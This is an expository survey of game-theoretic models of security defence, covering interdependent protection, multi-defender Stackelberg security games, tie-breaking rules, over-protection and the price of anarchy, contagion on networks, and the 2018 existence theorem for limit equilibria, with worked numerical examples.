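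Kunreuther and Heal's discussion of burglary is closer to a security game than the airline model, in which nobody chooses where to plant the bomb and p and q stay the same whatever the airlines do. Suppose a burglar picks one of ten identical houses at random and a theft costs 1,000. Each household expects to lose 100, so none buys an alarm for 105. If an insurer then makes one household install a visible alarm, the burglar avoids that house, and the other nine each expect to lose 111. An alarm is now worth buying, and each new one raises the risk for the houses still without one, until all ten households have alarms, at a total cost of 1,050, to prevent a single theft of 1,000.

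Hidden protection has the opposite effect. Kunreuther and Heal cite research by Ayres and Levitt on LoJack, a car tracking device. Thieves cannot tell which cars have it, so it protects every car in the area, and the owners who install it receive less than a tenth of the total benefit. Agencies may therefore protect too little or too much depending on whether attackers can see the protection.

In *Interdependent Defense Games*, Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz (2012) added an attacker who chooses at most one site to attack, at the same time as each site's defender decides whether to protect it. No combination of definite choices is stable in their model, because a defender who knew the attack was coming would protect the site, and the attacker would then do better elsewhere. But by Nash's theorem, the game has an equilibrium in which players randomise.

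Chan and colleagues worked out all the equilibria for the case in which a site's protection stops direct attacks but not damage passed on by a neighbour. Among sites that protect themselves some of the time, those whose failure would do more harm to their neighbours do so more often. Each site tries to limit only its own losses, but the attacker wants to cause as much damage as possible and so favours sites from which damage spreads. The threat of attack therefore makes sites act as if they gave some weight to their neighbours' losses.

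### Several leaders and one follower

If the attacker instead watches the agencies before choosing, the agencies are leaders and the attacker is their shared follower. Mathematicians had already found that such games may have no equilibrium. *A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games* (Kulkarni and Shanbhag, 2012) discusses a small example based on work by Pang and Fukushima. Two leaders choose numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and the follower replies with y = 1 − x₁ − x₂, or with 0 if that is negative. Leader 1 wants to minimize x₁/2 + y, and leader 2 wants to maximize x₂/2 + y.

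Leader 1's best choice is always 1 − x₂, which brings y down to 0 at the lowest cost. Leader 2's best choice is 0 if x₁ is below 1/2 and 1 if x₁ is above 1/2. If leader 2 chooses 0, leader 1 chooses 1. Leader 2 then switches to 1, leader 1 switches to 0, and leader 2 returns to 0, so no pair of choices is stable. The standard existence theorem does not apply because leader 2 does well at either extreme and badly in between, which means its payoff is not quasiconcave. The follower never faces a tie in this game, and the payoffs never jump.

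A further difficulty arises when the follower has several best replies. Each leader must then form a conjecture about which one the follower will choose, and two optimistic leaders may form different conjectures. Kulkarni and Shanbhag propose that each leader's choice must also be consistent with the conjectures of all the others. In the example, this makes x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 an equilibrium, with both leaders expecting y = 0. But leader 2 would still gain by switching to 0, and stays at 1 only because the new rule forbids any move that would make leader 1's conjecture wrong, whereas no comparable rule stops a police force from changing its patrols.

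Kulkarni and Shanbhag (2014), in *An Existence Result for Hierarchical Stackelberg v/s Stackelberg Games*, later proved that an equilibrium exists without that rule for a class of games in which all the leaders place the same value on the follower's reply. This condition holds for agencies that suffer equally from any attack and pay for their own patrols, but not for agencies that each want the attacker to go elsewhere. *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* (2025) defined an equilibrium in which leaders hold conjectures about each other's strategies as well as the follower's.

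### Why optimistic tie-breaking fails

*Multi-Defender Security Games on Networks* (Smith, Vorobeychik and Letchford, 2014) found that the optimistic rule can make several defenders invest far too little in protection, simply because the rule assumes a single defender. *Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) illustrates the problem with two defenders who each guard one target. Each values its own target at 1 and the other's at 0, and protecting a target costs very little.

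Suppose that neither defender protects its target. The two targets are then equally attractive to the attacker, and under the optimistic rule each defender assumes that the attacker will choose the other one. Each expects to keep its full value of 1 and has no reason to spend anything on protection, so this is an equilibrium. But the attacker will certainly strike one of the targets. The defender of that target would have done better to protect it with a small probability, because the attacker would then have chosen the other one. Lou and colleagues point out that inconsistent beliefs can therefore produce a nonsensical equilibrium as well as prevent one from existing.

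A single defender can make a small adjustment to coverage that justifies the optimistic tie-breaking rule, but two defenders cannot both do so. One needs the left target to have more coverage than the right, so that the attacker goes right, while the other needs it to have less, so that the attacker goes left.

Lou and colleagues therefore use the uniform rule, under which the attacker picks each of the tied targets with equal probability. They call the solution an average-case Stackelberg equilibrium. With this rule, all defenders expect the same reply to any set of plans. A rule that gave every tie to a particular target named in advance would also ensure this, but the uniform rule has the advantage of treating identical targets alike.

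### One target per agency

In the simplest model, each of n ≥ 2 agencies guards one target. An agency loses v if the attacker strikes its target while it is unprotected, and nothing otherwise. Coverage q costs the agency cq, whether or not an attack comes. An agency can buy as much protection as it likes, up to full coverage, rather than having to divide a fixed number of patrols among targets.

The attacker strikes the target with the least coverage and chooses at random if several tie. When all the agencies have coverage q, each expects to lose cq + (1 − q)v/n, the cost of its protection plus its expected loss from an attack.

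Lou and Vorobeychik prove in *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi Defender Security Games* that this game has an equilibrium only if v is at least c, and that every target then has full coverage. The proof rules out everything else:

1. All targets must have the same coverage. If one has more than the lowest level, the attacker never strikes it, and its agency could save money by reducing its coverage slightly.
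2. The common level cannot be below 1. An agency that raises its coverage by a tiny amount δ sends the attacker elsewhere. It saves (1 − q)v/n and pays only cδ more, and it can make δ as small as it likes.
3. With full coverage everywhere, each agency pays c. If one reduces its coverage to q′, the attacker is certain to strike its target, and it expects to lose cq′ + (1 − q′)v. That is more than c by (1 − q′)(v − c), so the agency has no reason to reduce its coverage if v is at least c. If v is less than c, it gains by doing so, and no equilibrium exists.

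The second step depends on the jump in an agency's payoff at a tie. Any extra coverage, however small, removes the agency's entire share of the risk. The jump gets smaller as coverage rises and disappears only at full coverage, where an attack does no damage.

Leaving every target unprotected is not stable either, even when protection costs more than the target is worth (v is less than c), because any one agency could then escape the attack at almost no cost.

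The outcome depends heavily on whether the attacker can observe the patrols. With 20 agencies, v = 10 and c = 1, an attacker who cannot see the patrols could pick a target at random, giving each agency an expected loss of 10/20 = 0.5. Protection would cost 1, so no agency would protect its target, and the agencies would lose 10 in total. No agency protects its target in any equilibrium of that game. If the attacker can see the patrols, each agency tries to be better protected than the others, and all 20 end up paying for full protection, at a total cost of 20. A single defender under the subset rule, by contrast, can use the same plan against both kinds of attacker.

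### Several targets per agency

Lou and Vorobeychik then give each agency k targets, while the attacker still strikes only one target in all. Fully protecting its targets now costs an agency kc, but it loses at most v if it protects none. An equilibrium therefore exists only if v is at least kc, and in that equilibrium every target again has full coverage.

The condition involves k because an agency that gives up one target has no reason to protect its others. The attacker goes to the target with the least coverage, so any extra coverage elsewhere is wasted. If an agency can gain by deviating from full protection, its best deviation is therefore to protect none of its targets. An agency with many targets has less incentive to keep protecting them because it has to pay to cover them all to avoid a single attack.

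If v is less than kc, the agencies could keep raising and cutting their coverage forever. Suppose that two agencies have 12 targets each, with v = 10 and c = 1. Starting from no protection, each can avoid the attack by having slightly more coverage than the other, so coverage rises. Coverage q costs an agency 12q. Once q reaches 10/12, this equals the loss from an attack, and beyond that point an agency does better to drop its coverage to zero and accept the loss. The other agency can then cut its own coverage almost to zero and still be safe. But then the first agency can avoid the attack with only slightly more coverage than that, so coverage starts to rise again.

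For such cases, Lou and Vorobeychik look for the ε-equilibrium with the smallest ε. Every target then has coverage v/(kc), and

ε = v(kc − v)/(nkc).

In the example, coverage is 10/12, or 0.833. Each agency spends 10 on protection. The attacker chooses one of its targets half the time and succeeds with probability 1/6, which adds an expected loss of 0.833. The agency can avoid this loss by raising its coverage very slightly. It would also save 0.833 by dropping all protection, because it would then lose exactly 10. Raising coverage would save more if coverage were lower, and dropping protection would save more if coverage were higher, so ε is 0.833, about 8% of what each agency expects to lose.

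The next table shows how the results change with the number of targets, still with two agencies, v = 10 and c = 1. The last column is the price of anarchy, which is the agencies' total loss divided by the lowest total they could achieve together.

| Targets per agency | Coverage | Smallest ε | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 2.17 |
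| 20 | 0.500 | 2.500 | 2.50 |

Lou and Vorobeychik treat the best ε-equilibrium as a prediction of what the agencies will do. That is reasonable when ε is small, as it is with many agencies, because ε is at most v/n. It is much less convincing for the case in the last row of the table, where each agency expects to lose 12.5 and could reduce that loss by a fifth by changing its plan. The difficulty is more serious than in the single-defender game with targets A and B. Here ε cannot go below a fixed positive number, so no plans are even nearly stable.

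### Over-protection and the price of anarchy

A single planner in charge of all nk targets would never protect only some of them, because the attacker would attack one of the others. The planner either protects everything, at a cost of nkc, or protects nothing and loses v. Full protection is better only if v is at least nkc.

Each agency compares v only with kc, the cost of protecting its own targets. When v lies between kc and nkc, the agencies protect every target, although together they would be better off protecting none. The price of anarchy is then nkc/v, or nc/v with one target per agency. For the 20 agencies with v = 10 and c = 1, it is 2. With 100 such agencies it would be 10, because they would spend 100 to prevent a loss of 10.

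Where there is no exact equilibrium, the price of anarchy in the best ε-equilibrium is n + 1 − v/(kc). For the two agencies with 12 targets each, this is 3 − 0.833, or about 2.17. Their total loss is 21.67, whereas they would have lost 10 by leaving everything unprotected. Each agency spends exactly v on protection in every such ε-equilibrium, so together they spend n times the loss from a successful attack.

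When an agency adds protection, it benefits because the attacker goes to another agency's targets instead. Lou and Vorobeychik call this a negative externality, a harm that one party's decision imposes on others. They expect the agencies to keep responding to each other's increases until they spend much more than is best for the group.

They suggest that taxes or penalties might help. In the model with one target per agency, though, a tax that keeps the cost of protection below v leaves every target fully protected and only makes the agencies pay more. A tax that raises the cost above v removes the equilibrium. With v = 10 and c = 1, that tax would have to be more than nine times the cost of the protection itself. A ceiling on coverage would work better in this model. If every agency were at the ceiling, none could protect its target more than the others, and none would want to fall below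 the ceiling and attract the attack.

The model judges "over-protection" only by the defenders' losses and costs, and v is the loss to the agency that owns the target. If a successful attack also harms passengers, customers or other people whose losses the agency doesn't bear, the true loss is greater than v, and full protection may be right for society even though it is wasteful for the agencies. The model also assumes that the attacker will always strike somewhere, so it gives no value to protection that would deter the attacker from striking at all.

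### When an attack hurts even if it fails

Both models so far assume that an agency loses nothing from a failed attack. The general model drops this assumption. Each target gives its agency Ω if the attacker goes elsewhere, Uᶜ if the attacker strikes it while it is covered and Uᵘ if the attacker strikes it while it is uncovered, where Ω is at least Uᶜ and Uᶜ is at least Uᵘ. An equilibrium exists if and only if

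Uᶜ − Uᵘ ≥ kc − (n − 1)(Ω − Uᶜ)/n,

and every target again has full coverage. The last term makes the condition easier to meet. An agency that gives up is certain to suffer the attack, while one that keeps its targets fully protected has only a 1/n chance of it. If even a failed attack is harmful, that difference is a further reason to stay in the race.

If the condition fails and Ω − Uᵘ is at most kc, the best ε-equilibrium has coverage (Ω − Uᵘ)/(kc). With Ω = Uᶜ = 0 and Uᵘ = −v, all these formulas reduce to the earlier ones.

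In the simpler models, the price of anarchy grows without limit as agencies are added. Lou and Vorobeychik were surprised to find that in the general model it approaches a constant if all the payoffs are negative and Ω is not zero. Where an exact equilibrium exists, the constant is 1 − c/Ω, which is 2 when c = 1 and Ω = −1. They conclude that the unlimited growth is a special case.

This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the ratio depends on where the payoff scale has its zero. Take the payoffs from their own illustration, Ω = −1, Uᶜ = −2 and Uᵘ = −10, with c = 1, and suppose that there are 20 agencies with five targets each. Adding 1 to all three payoffs changes no agency's incentives, yet it changes the price of anarchy a great deal:

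| Ω, Uᶜ, Uᵘ | Total loss in equilibrium | Lowest possible total loss | Excess loss | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −2, −10 | 201 | 109 | 92 | 1.84 |
| 0, −1, −9 | 101 | 9 | 92 | 11.2 |

In the first row, 99 of the 100 targets lose 1 each without being attacked, both in equilibrium and at the optimum. This shared loss grows with the number of agencies and keeps the ratio low despite the waste. In both rows the agencies lose 92 more than they need to, and each additional agency adds another 5. The bound therefore applies only to the ratio, and the waste can grow without limit.

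### Networks in which damage spreads

In all these models, a defender's protection only harms its neighbours. Lou and colleagues also wanted to study targets that depend on one another, as in a power grid, where separate companies run connected parts and a failure in one can spread to the rest. One company's protection then also helps the others, as in the airline model, but here the attacker observes the protection and chooses where to strike.

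They represent the targets as nodes of a network and take their model of contagion from *Computing Optimal Security Strategies for Interdependent Assets* (Letchford and Vorobeychik, 2012). If an attack on a node succeeds, the failure spreads to each neighbouring node with a fixed probability. Each newly affected node can spread the failure in the same way, but a failure has only one chance to travel along any link, and failed nodes do not recover.

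Contagion reduces the benefit of sending the attacker elsewhere. Suppose that two agencies own neighbouring nodes worth 1 each. If failures spread between them with probability 0.7, a successful attack on the second node gives the first agency an expected loss of 0.7. Diverting the attack from its own node therefore reduces its expected loss by only 0.3. Contagion also means that protecting its own node benefits its neighbour, but the agency ignores that benefit when it decides how much to spend.

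There is no general formula for the outcome, so Lou and colleagues used simulations. They built networks of 64 targets in three forms:

- a grid
- an Erdős–Rényi network, in which links are placed at random
- a preferential attachment network, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links, so that a few become hubs

The researchers divided each network among different numbers of defenders, from one in charge of every node to 64 with one node each. They used software to draw the boundaries with as few links as possible between different defenders' nodes. They used 40 samples for each combination of settings and repeated the analysis on parts of three real power networks.

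When contagion was weak (a failure spread along a link with a probability of 0.1 to 0.3), the results resembled those for independent targets. The best policy was to protect very little. Dividing the network among a few defenders made almost no difference, but dividing it among many increased over-protection and sharply reduced total welfare. The result was worst when every node had its own defender. On a 64-node grid with a spreading probability of 0.1, a single defender left every node unprotected, while 64 separate defenders protected all of them fully.

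A defender with several nodes has less reason to join the race to raise coverage, because protecting one of its nodes may simply send the attacker to another. In the model with independent targets, the defender could avoid this by raising coverage equally on all its targets. In a network, however, a failure would spread further from some of its nodes than from others, and an attack on a neighbour may still reach the defender.

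When contagion was strong, moderate decentralisation did worst in all three synthetic networks. With a handful of defenders, protection fell well below the best level. The nodes that most needed protection were often central ones near the boundaries between defenders, and no single defender gained enough from protecting them. With one defender per node, protection rose again and welfare came close to the optimum.

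Two errors probably cancel out. Owners of single nodes ignore how their protection benefits others, which makes them protect too little, but they also try to divert the attacker, which makes them protect too much. When contagion is strong, a high level of protection is best, and competition to divert the attacker happens to produce it. If this explanation is right, the good result is weak evidence for dividing a system into as many parts as possible, because it depends on how the two incentives balance. With weak contagion, the same division gave the worst result.

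The results for the real power networks were most like those for the grid. This surprised Lou and colleagues because the other two synthetic forms are partly meant to imitate real networks. Over-protection was the main problem even when failures spread fairly easily, but it became serious only with many defenders. Welfare stayed near the optimum at most levels of decentralisation, so the warning about moderate decentralisation applies much less clearly to these networks than to the synthetic ones.

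Power networks often contain chains of nodes that connect to the rest of the network at a single point. The node at that point received most of the protection, because a failure has to pass through it to reach the rest of the chain. With more defenders, boundaries cut through these chains and the pattern weakened. In the synthetic networks, central nodes also received more protection than others when contagion was weak, but this difference largely disappeared when contagion was strong.

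Smith and colleagues reported in 2014 that defenders tend to protect too much, even when protection brings large benefits to others. In the later simulations, however, defenders protected too little when contagion was strong and there were a moderate number of defenders. The journal version of *Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2017) therefore states that defenders can over-invest or under-invest, depending on the network and on how easily failures spread.

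### What a heuristic search can show

The network results come from a heuristic search, which often finds good answers but does not guarantee them. It starts with a set of protection plans and lets one defender at a time switch to its best reply. If no defender can gain by switching, the plans are an equilibrium. The process can also cycle without reaching an equilibrium, as it would for the two agencies with 12 targets each, so the program restarts many times from random plans. It keeps the set of plans with the smallest regret, which is the most that any defender could gain by changing its own plan.

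Lou and colleagues tested this method on games with two defenders and 10 targets and on games with five defenders and 20 targets. After 1,000 steps, it had found plans with less regret than the alternatives did, including purely random search and simulated annealing, a standard method that sometimes accepts worse plans to avoid getting stuck. It could also handle 64 defenders, whereas an earlier general method had handled only two to four leaders.

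If the program correctly calculates each defender's best reply, a regret of 0.01 means the plans are an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.01, and a regret of zero means they are an exact equilibrium. The search may miss an equilibrium, so failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Finding one also doesn't rule out others that are much better or worse, as in the game with two airlines. The choice of starting plans can affect which equilibrium the search finds, and here the starting plans always included full protection everywhere and no protection anywhere.

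Ties are also a problem. A computer cannot reliably detect when two targets are exactly equally attractive, so the program treats them as tied if they differ by less than a small tolerance. In the models with independent targets, whether an equilibrium exists depends on what happens at an exact tie and very close to one. The program therefore solves a slightly different game, and its results cannot establish whether the game in the theorems has an exact equilibrium.

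Experiments by Chan and colleagues give a reason for caution about the plans themselves. They applied a different search method to their simultaneous game on a 27,106-node map of the Internet. In one game with fixed payoffs, every run found an exact equilibrium in which no node paid for protection. The attacker spread its attacks over almost all the nodes in some of these equilibria and limited them to a small group in the others.

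In games with random payoffs, the search found only approximate equilibria, and the coverage in them depended on ε, which measures how far the approximation is from exact. When ε was 0.009, most nodes either almost always protected themselves or almost never did. As ε fell towards 0.001, more nodes protected themselves about half the time, and the attacker spread its attacks more widely. Moderate decentralisation gave poor results in all three of Lou and colleagues' synthetic networks, so this pattern is unlikely to be an accident of the search, but the exact levels of coverage and welfare are less certain.

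## Agencies that guard the same targets with different priorities: the 2018 existence theorem

In the previous models, each agency guarded its own targets and could buy as much protection as it wanted. But at a shared port, the city police and the Coast Guard can patrol the same ferry terminal, and neither can add boats at will. In the 2018 model that Gan and colleagues designed for this situation, each agency has a fixed number of patrols, which it can send to any target, and the agencies may disagree about which attack would be worst. Under one mild assumption, the agencies always have plans that are stable to within any margin, however small.

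Agency i has kᵢ patrols. Each patrol protects one target at a time, because the model has no schedules. The agency's plan sets the probability xᵢⱼ that it protects target j. No probability can exceed 1, and they can add up to at most kᵢ. The agency can carry out any plan within these limits. *Coalition Formation in Multi-defender Security Games* (Mutzari, Gan and Kraus, 2021) gives the example of an agency with two patrols that wants to protect three targets with probabilities 0.6, 1 and 0.4. It can send its patrols to the first two targets on 60% of days and to the last two on the other 40%.

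The agencies draw their daily assignments separately, so the coverage of target j is again 1 − (1 − x₁ⱼ)(1 − x₂ⱼ)…(1 − xₙⱼ). The payoffs also work as before, except that each agency has its own Dᶜ and Dᵘ for every target. A mild assumption is that every agency prefers every attack to fail, wherever it happens. This excludes an agency that is completely indifferent to its neighbours' targets, but any stake in them, however small, is enough to satisfy the assumption.

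The fixed number of patrols removes the main cause of instability in Lou and Vorobeychik's model, where an agency could save money by no longer defending targets. Here using a patrol costs nothing, so agencies competing to raise coverage continue until every patrol is in use.

### Why the agencies expect the worst at a tie

As in the earlier models, agencies that disagree about the targets cannot all be right to assume that the attacker will break ties in their favor. Gan and colleagues give three reasons for adopting the pessimistic rule instead. With one defender, it leads to practically the same plan as the optimistic rule, since the defender stops just short of the tie. With several, it gives each agency a utility it can count on however the attacker breaks ties. In the approximate equilibria they construct, the attacker has a single best target, so all the agencies expect the same attack.

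Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022), in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*, call the rule overly pessimistic and unrealistic because, at a tie, each agency may expect an attack on a different target, although the attacker can strike only one. This is a fair criticism of what the agencies believe at an exact tie, but it barely applies to the approximate equilibria, which avoid ties. They also object that an agency's utility jumps at a tie, so a small error in estimating the attacker's payoffs can change the result completely. This objection is harder to answer.

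### Exact equilibria and the difficulty of finding out whether one exists

The game with targets A and B has no exact equilibrium under the pessimistic rule. Mutzari and colleagues show that the uniform rule does not solve the problem, using an example with one defender, two patrols, and two targets that are identical from the attacker's point of view. The defender gets 3 from a failed attack on the first target and 2 from a successful one, but only 1 or 0 from an attack on the second.

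If the defender protects both targets all the time, they are equally attractive to the attacker, and the defender gets 1 under the pessimistic rule and 2 under the uniform rule. If it leaves the first target unprotected with a small probability ε, the attacker chooses that target and the defender gets 3 − ε. The defender can get as close to 3 as it likes by making ε smaller, but no plan gives it exactly 3.

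Some games with several agencies have an exact equilibrium, but Gan and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given game has one is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their proof turns a well-known puzzle of this class, exact cover by 3-sets, into a security game. Given 3k items and a list of ℓ sets of three items each, the puzzle is to decide whether some k of the sets together contain every item exactly once. With six items and the sets {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, for example, the first and last sets are a solution.

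The game has one target for each item, ℓ − k extra targets, and one agency with a single patrol for each set. The payoffs are:

| Target | Agency, uncovered | Agency, covered | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item in the agency's set | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Any other item | 7 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Extra target | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the puzzle has a solution. The k agencies whose sets form it each divide their time equally among their three items, and every other agency stays at an extra target of its own. Each item has coverage 1/3 and each extra target has coverage 1, so every target is worth exactly 2 to the attacker. Each agency also gets exactly 2 from an attack on one of its own items or on an extra target. It would prefer an attack on any other item, but it has no patrols there to withdraw. No agency can gain by deviating, so this is an exact equilibrium.

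Now suppose the puzzle has no solution but the game has an equilibrium. All targets must be equally attractive to the attacker, because otherwise an agency could move some protection from a target with too much to the ones under threat. No agency can protect items outside its set, because it would gain by withdrawing that protection and drawing the attack there. Since no k sets contain all the items, more than k agencies must spend time on items, which leaves too few to guard every extra target full-time. For the attacker to stay indifferent, the items must then have coverage c below 1/3, and the extra targets must have coverage 3c.

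An agency now gets 6c from an attack on its own items and 1 + 3c from an attack on an extra target. The second payoff is larger whenever c is below 1/3, but a pessimistic agency expects the attack on its own items. Any agency that guards an extra target would therefore gain by protecting it slightly less, so that the attacker strikes there. This contradicts the assumption that the plans were an equilibrium.

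The game thus has an exact equilibrium only if the puzzle has a solution. The proof relies on payoffs that are exactly equal when coverage is 1/3, which suggests that the difficulty comes from requiring an exact equilibrium. Even this game always has an approximate equilibrium, which a computer can find quickly.

### Limit equilibria and the water-tank picture

A set of plans X is a limit equilibrium if some sequence of ε-equilibria converges to X as ε goes to zero. In the game with A and B, X is the plan at the tie, which a pessimistic defender would approach but not use.

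In their main theorem, Gan and colleagues prove that a limit equilibrium exists in every game in which all the agencies prefer every attack to fail. These games therefore have an ε-equilibrium for every ε above zero. In the proof, they also show how to construct the agencies' plans by picturing targets as tanks and coverage as water.

The vertical scale shows the attacker's utility decreasing upward, so a target becomes less attractive as the water in its tank rises. The tank's floor is at Aᵘ, the attacker's payoff when the target is uncovered, and its brim is at Aᶜ, the payoff when the target is covered. Its width is 1/(Aᵘ − Aᶜ), so every tank holds one unit of water, which corresponds to full coverage. If pipes connect the tanks, water flows to the most attractive targets until all the surfaces are at the same height. A tank whose floor is above that height stays dry, because the attacker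 prefers other targets even when this one is unprotected.

Coverage is level if every target that receives any protection is among the attacker's best choices. For each attacker utility u there is one level coverage, which gives each target

c = max{0, (Aᵘ − u)/(Aᵘ − Aᶜ)}.

In a simple case, a single defender with one patrol guards two targets worth 3 and 1 to the attacker. When the attacker's expected payoff u is 3/4, the formula gives coverage of 3/4 and 1/4, which together use up the patrol. A single defender can always find a strong equilibrium by dividing all its patrol time so that the attacker expects the same payoff from every covered target and no more from any uncovered one.

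When several agencies guard the same targets, some coverage is wasted because their patrols sometimes meet at the same target. If a target already has coverage c, the next agency must protect it with probability (g − c)/(1 − c) to raise its coverage to g, which is more than the missing g − c. The coverage level that the agencies reach therefore depends on how they divide up the targets. The stability of their plans also depends on this division, because an agency can always draw the attacker to a target by withdrawing its own patrols from it.

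### Three conditions for a limit equilibrium

Gan and colleagues prove that a set of plans is a limit equilibrium if it meets three conditions:

1. Coverage is level.
2. Every agency uses all its patrol time, or the water has reached the lowest brim, so that the attacker has a best target that is already fully covered.
3. There is a target t with some coverage such that no agency, by changing its own plan, can make the attacker choose a target that the agency prefers to t.

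To turn such plans into an ε-equilibrium, an agency that guards t reduces its protection there by a tiny amount δ, so that the attacker strictly prefers t. An agency that then changes its plan cannot make all the attacker's best targets less attractive at once, either because it has no patrol time to spare or because one of them is already fully covered. Apart from the reduction at t, the target the attacker then chooses is therefore no better protected than before, and by the third condition the agency does not prefer it to t. The agency can gain at most what it lost through the reduction, which is no more than δ(Dᶜ − Dᵘ) at target t and shrinks to zero with δ.

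Proving the theorem then requires only finding plans that meet all three conditions. This is easiest with non-overlapping payoffs, where each agency's ranking of the targets never depends on their coverage. For any two targets, even a failed attack on one is worse for the agency than a successful attack on the other. One target is more important to an agency than another if an attack on it would be worse for that agency.

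The procedure first sets a goal line, the height to which the water should rise in every tank. The agencies then take turns. Each one fills targets up to the line in order of their importance to it, skipping any that earlier agencies have already filled, until it runs out of patrol time or every target has reached the line. Let t be the last target to receive any protection.

No agency protects a target that is less important to it than t. An agency moves on from a target only when the water there has reached the line, and the water at t did not reach the line until the very end, so every earlier agency must have run out of patrol time at t or before coming to it. The targets where an agency would rather have the attack are those less important to it than t, and it has no patrols there to withdraw. If the agencies have also used up their time and the water has reached the line at every target,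 all three conditions hold.

An arbitrary goal line will usually be too high, so that the agencies run out of time before the water reaches it, or too low, so that they have time left over. The surplus changes continuously as the line moves, so somewhere between a line with a surplus and one with a shortage is a line for which the patrols are exactly enough.

There may be no zero point if the agencies have many patrols, because a target can reach full coverage while some patrols are still free. Gan and colleagues handle this case by splitting the procedure into two rounds. Each agency works out which target it would expect the attacker to strike if every target had full coverage. In the first round it covers only the targets that are more important to it than that one, and in the second it covers the rest. An agency with patrol time left over then cannot gain by using it, because the attacker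 can still strike the fully covered target, and a pessimistic agency cannot count on a better outcome. Mutzari and colleagues expect such games to be rare, since agencies seldom have enough patrols to protect an attractive target completely.

### Two agencies and three targets

Suppose the attacker's payoffs are the same at targets A, B and C, and two agencies have one patrol each. The first agency considers A the most important target, then B, then C. It loses 10 if an attack on A succeeds and 7 if it fails. The corresponding losses are 6 and 3 at B, and 2 and 1 at C. The second agency has the same payoffs with A and C exchanged.

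Let s be the coverage at the zero point. The first agency protects A with probability s and spends the remaining 1 − s of its time at B. The second does the same with C and B. This gives the same equation as the 2013 example with a row of three targets, 1 − s² = s, so every target has coverage 0.618. B is the last target to receive protection, so the attacker strikes B, which is second on both agencies' lists.

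In the 2013 example, each patrol could reach only two of the targets. Here each patrol can reach all three, but neither agency wants to protect the target that it would rather see attacked.

The next table shows what happens if the first agency changes its plan and the second does not. In the first row, the attacker is assumed to break the tie by striking B.

| Time at A, B and C | Target the attacker strikes | First agency's utility |
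|---|---|---|
| 0.618, 0.382, 0 | B | −4.15 |
| 0.718, 0.282, 0 | B | −4.33 |
| 0.618, 0.282, 0.1 | B | −4.33 |
| 1, 0, 0 | B | −4.85 |
| 0.518, 0.482, 0 | A | −8.45 |
| 0, 0, 1 | A | −10 |

The first agency would most like an attack on C, which would give it a utility of −1.38, but to bring one about it would have to make C the least covered target. It cannot reduce coverage at C, because only the second agency patrols there, and it cannot raise coverage at both A and B, because it has no time left. The second agency is in the same position with regard to A.

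At the exact tie, a pessimistic first agency would expect an attack on A and a utility of −8.15. It can avoid this by spending 0.01 less of its time at B, which reduces B's coverage from 0.618 to 0.612 and makes B the attacker's only best choice. The first agency's utility is then 0.019 lower than if the attacker had chosen B at the exact tie, and neither agency could gain more than 0.019 by changing its plan. The plans are therefore an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.019, and a smaller reduction in time at B gives a smaller ε.

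This also explains why small adjustments work here but failed for two defenders who each guarded one target. The agencies still disagree about which target they want attacked, but neither patrols the one it would prefer.

The attacker strikes B in every limit equilibrium of this game. If A were the target, the first agency could station its patrol there permanently, and the attacker would go to B or C instead. If C were the target, the second agency could protect it in the same way. Gan, Elkind and colleagues (2020) use this argument in *Mechanism Design for Defense Coordination in Security Games* for a game with three agencies and five targets, where the attacker also strikes the same target in every equilibrium.

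Other games have several limit equilibria. The same paper describes two agencies with one patrol each and two targets that are identical to the attacker. Each agency guards the target that matters more to it, so both targets have full coverage. An attack on either target is then consistent with equilibrium, and each agency would prefer an attack on the other's priority. Under the 2018 procedure, the attacker strikes the priority of the agency that takes its turn last. The theorem therefore guarantees that a stable outcome exists, but it does not show which one the agencies will reach or how good it will be for them. In 2018, Gan and colleagues left open the question of the price of anarchy in their model.

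### When coverage changes an agency's ranking

Most agencies will have overlapping payoffs. Suppose that an agency loses 10 from a successful attack on one target and 2 from a failed one, while at a second target it loses 6 from a successful attack and 5 from a failed one. If both targets have coverage 1/4, the agency loses 8 on average from an attack on the first and 5.75 from an attack on the second. If both have coverage 3/4, it loses 4 and 5.25. The first target is more important to the agency when both have coverage below 4/7, and the second is more important above that.

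This makes the procedure circular, because it needs the agencies' rankings to produce the coverage, but the rankings depend on the coverage. Gan and colleagues therefore divide the possible heights of the goal line into intervals within which no agency's ranking changes. They run the procedure once for each interval, using that interval's rankings, and note the height that the water reaches. If that height lies within the same interval, the rankings were correct and the plans are a limit equilibrium.

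If no interval passes this test, the result for the first interval must lie further along the scale, and the result for the last must lie further back. Somewhere between them, two neighbouring intervals must then have results on opposite sides of their shared boundary.

The solution is to set the goal line at that boundary and merge the two plans. Each agency distributes a share θ of its patrol time according to one interval's rankings and the rest according to the other's. At this goal line, using only one set of rankings would leave the agencies with spare time and using only the other would leave them with too little, so for some θ between 0 and 1 their time is exactly enough.

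The merged plans are stable because an agency whose ranking of two targets switches at the boundary is indifferent there between attacks on them. It therefore cannot use patrol time distributed according to either ranking to draw the attacker to a target that it prefers to t.

### Computing the plans

The example with three targets shows that a limit equilibrium may involve irrational numbers, so a computer can only approximate it. Gan and colleagues prove that the time needed to do so grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the number of digits required. Their algorithm first finds all the points where an agency's ranking of two targets switches. With three agencies and 100 targets, it has to check only 14,850 combinations of an agency and a pair of targets. It then finds the zero points, and θ if necessary, by repeatedly halving the range in which they can lie.

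The proof is hardest for targets that are almost fully covered. The time that the next agency must spend at such a target, (g − c)/(1 − c), is very sensitive to small errors when c is close to 1. Gan and colleagues assume that all payoffs are whole numbers, which keeps c far enough from 1 to prevent a slow search.

A plan very close to a limit equilibrium can still be unsafe to use. If rounding left A with slightly less coverage than B in the example, the attacker would strike A and the first agency's utility would fall from about −4.15 to −8.15. The agencies should therefore reduce the coverage at t by more than the rounding error.

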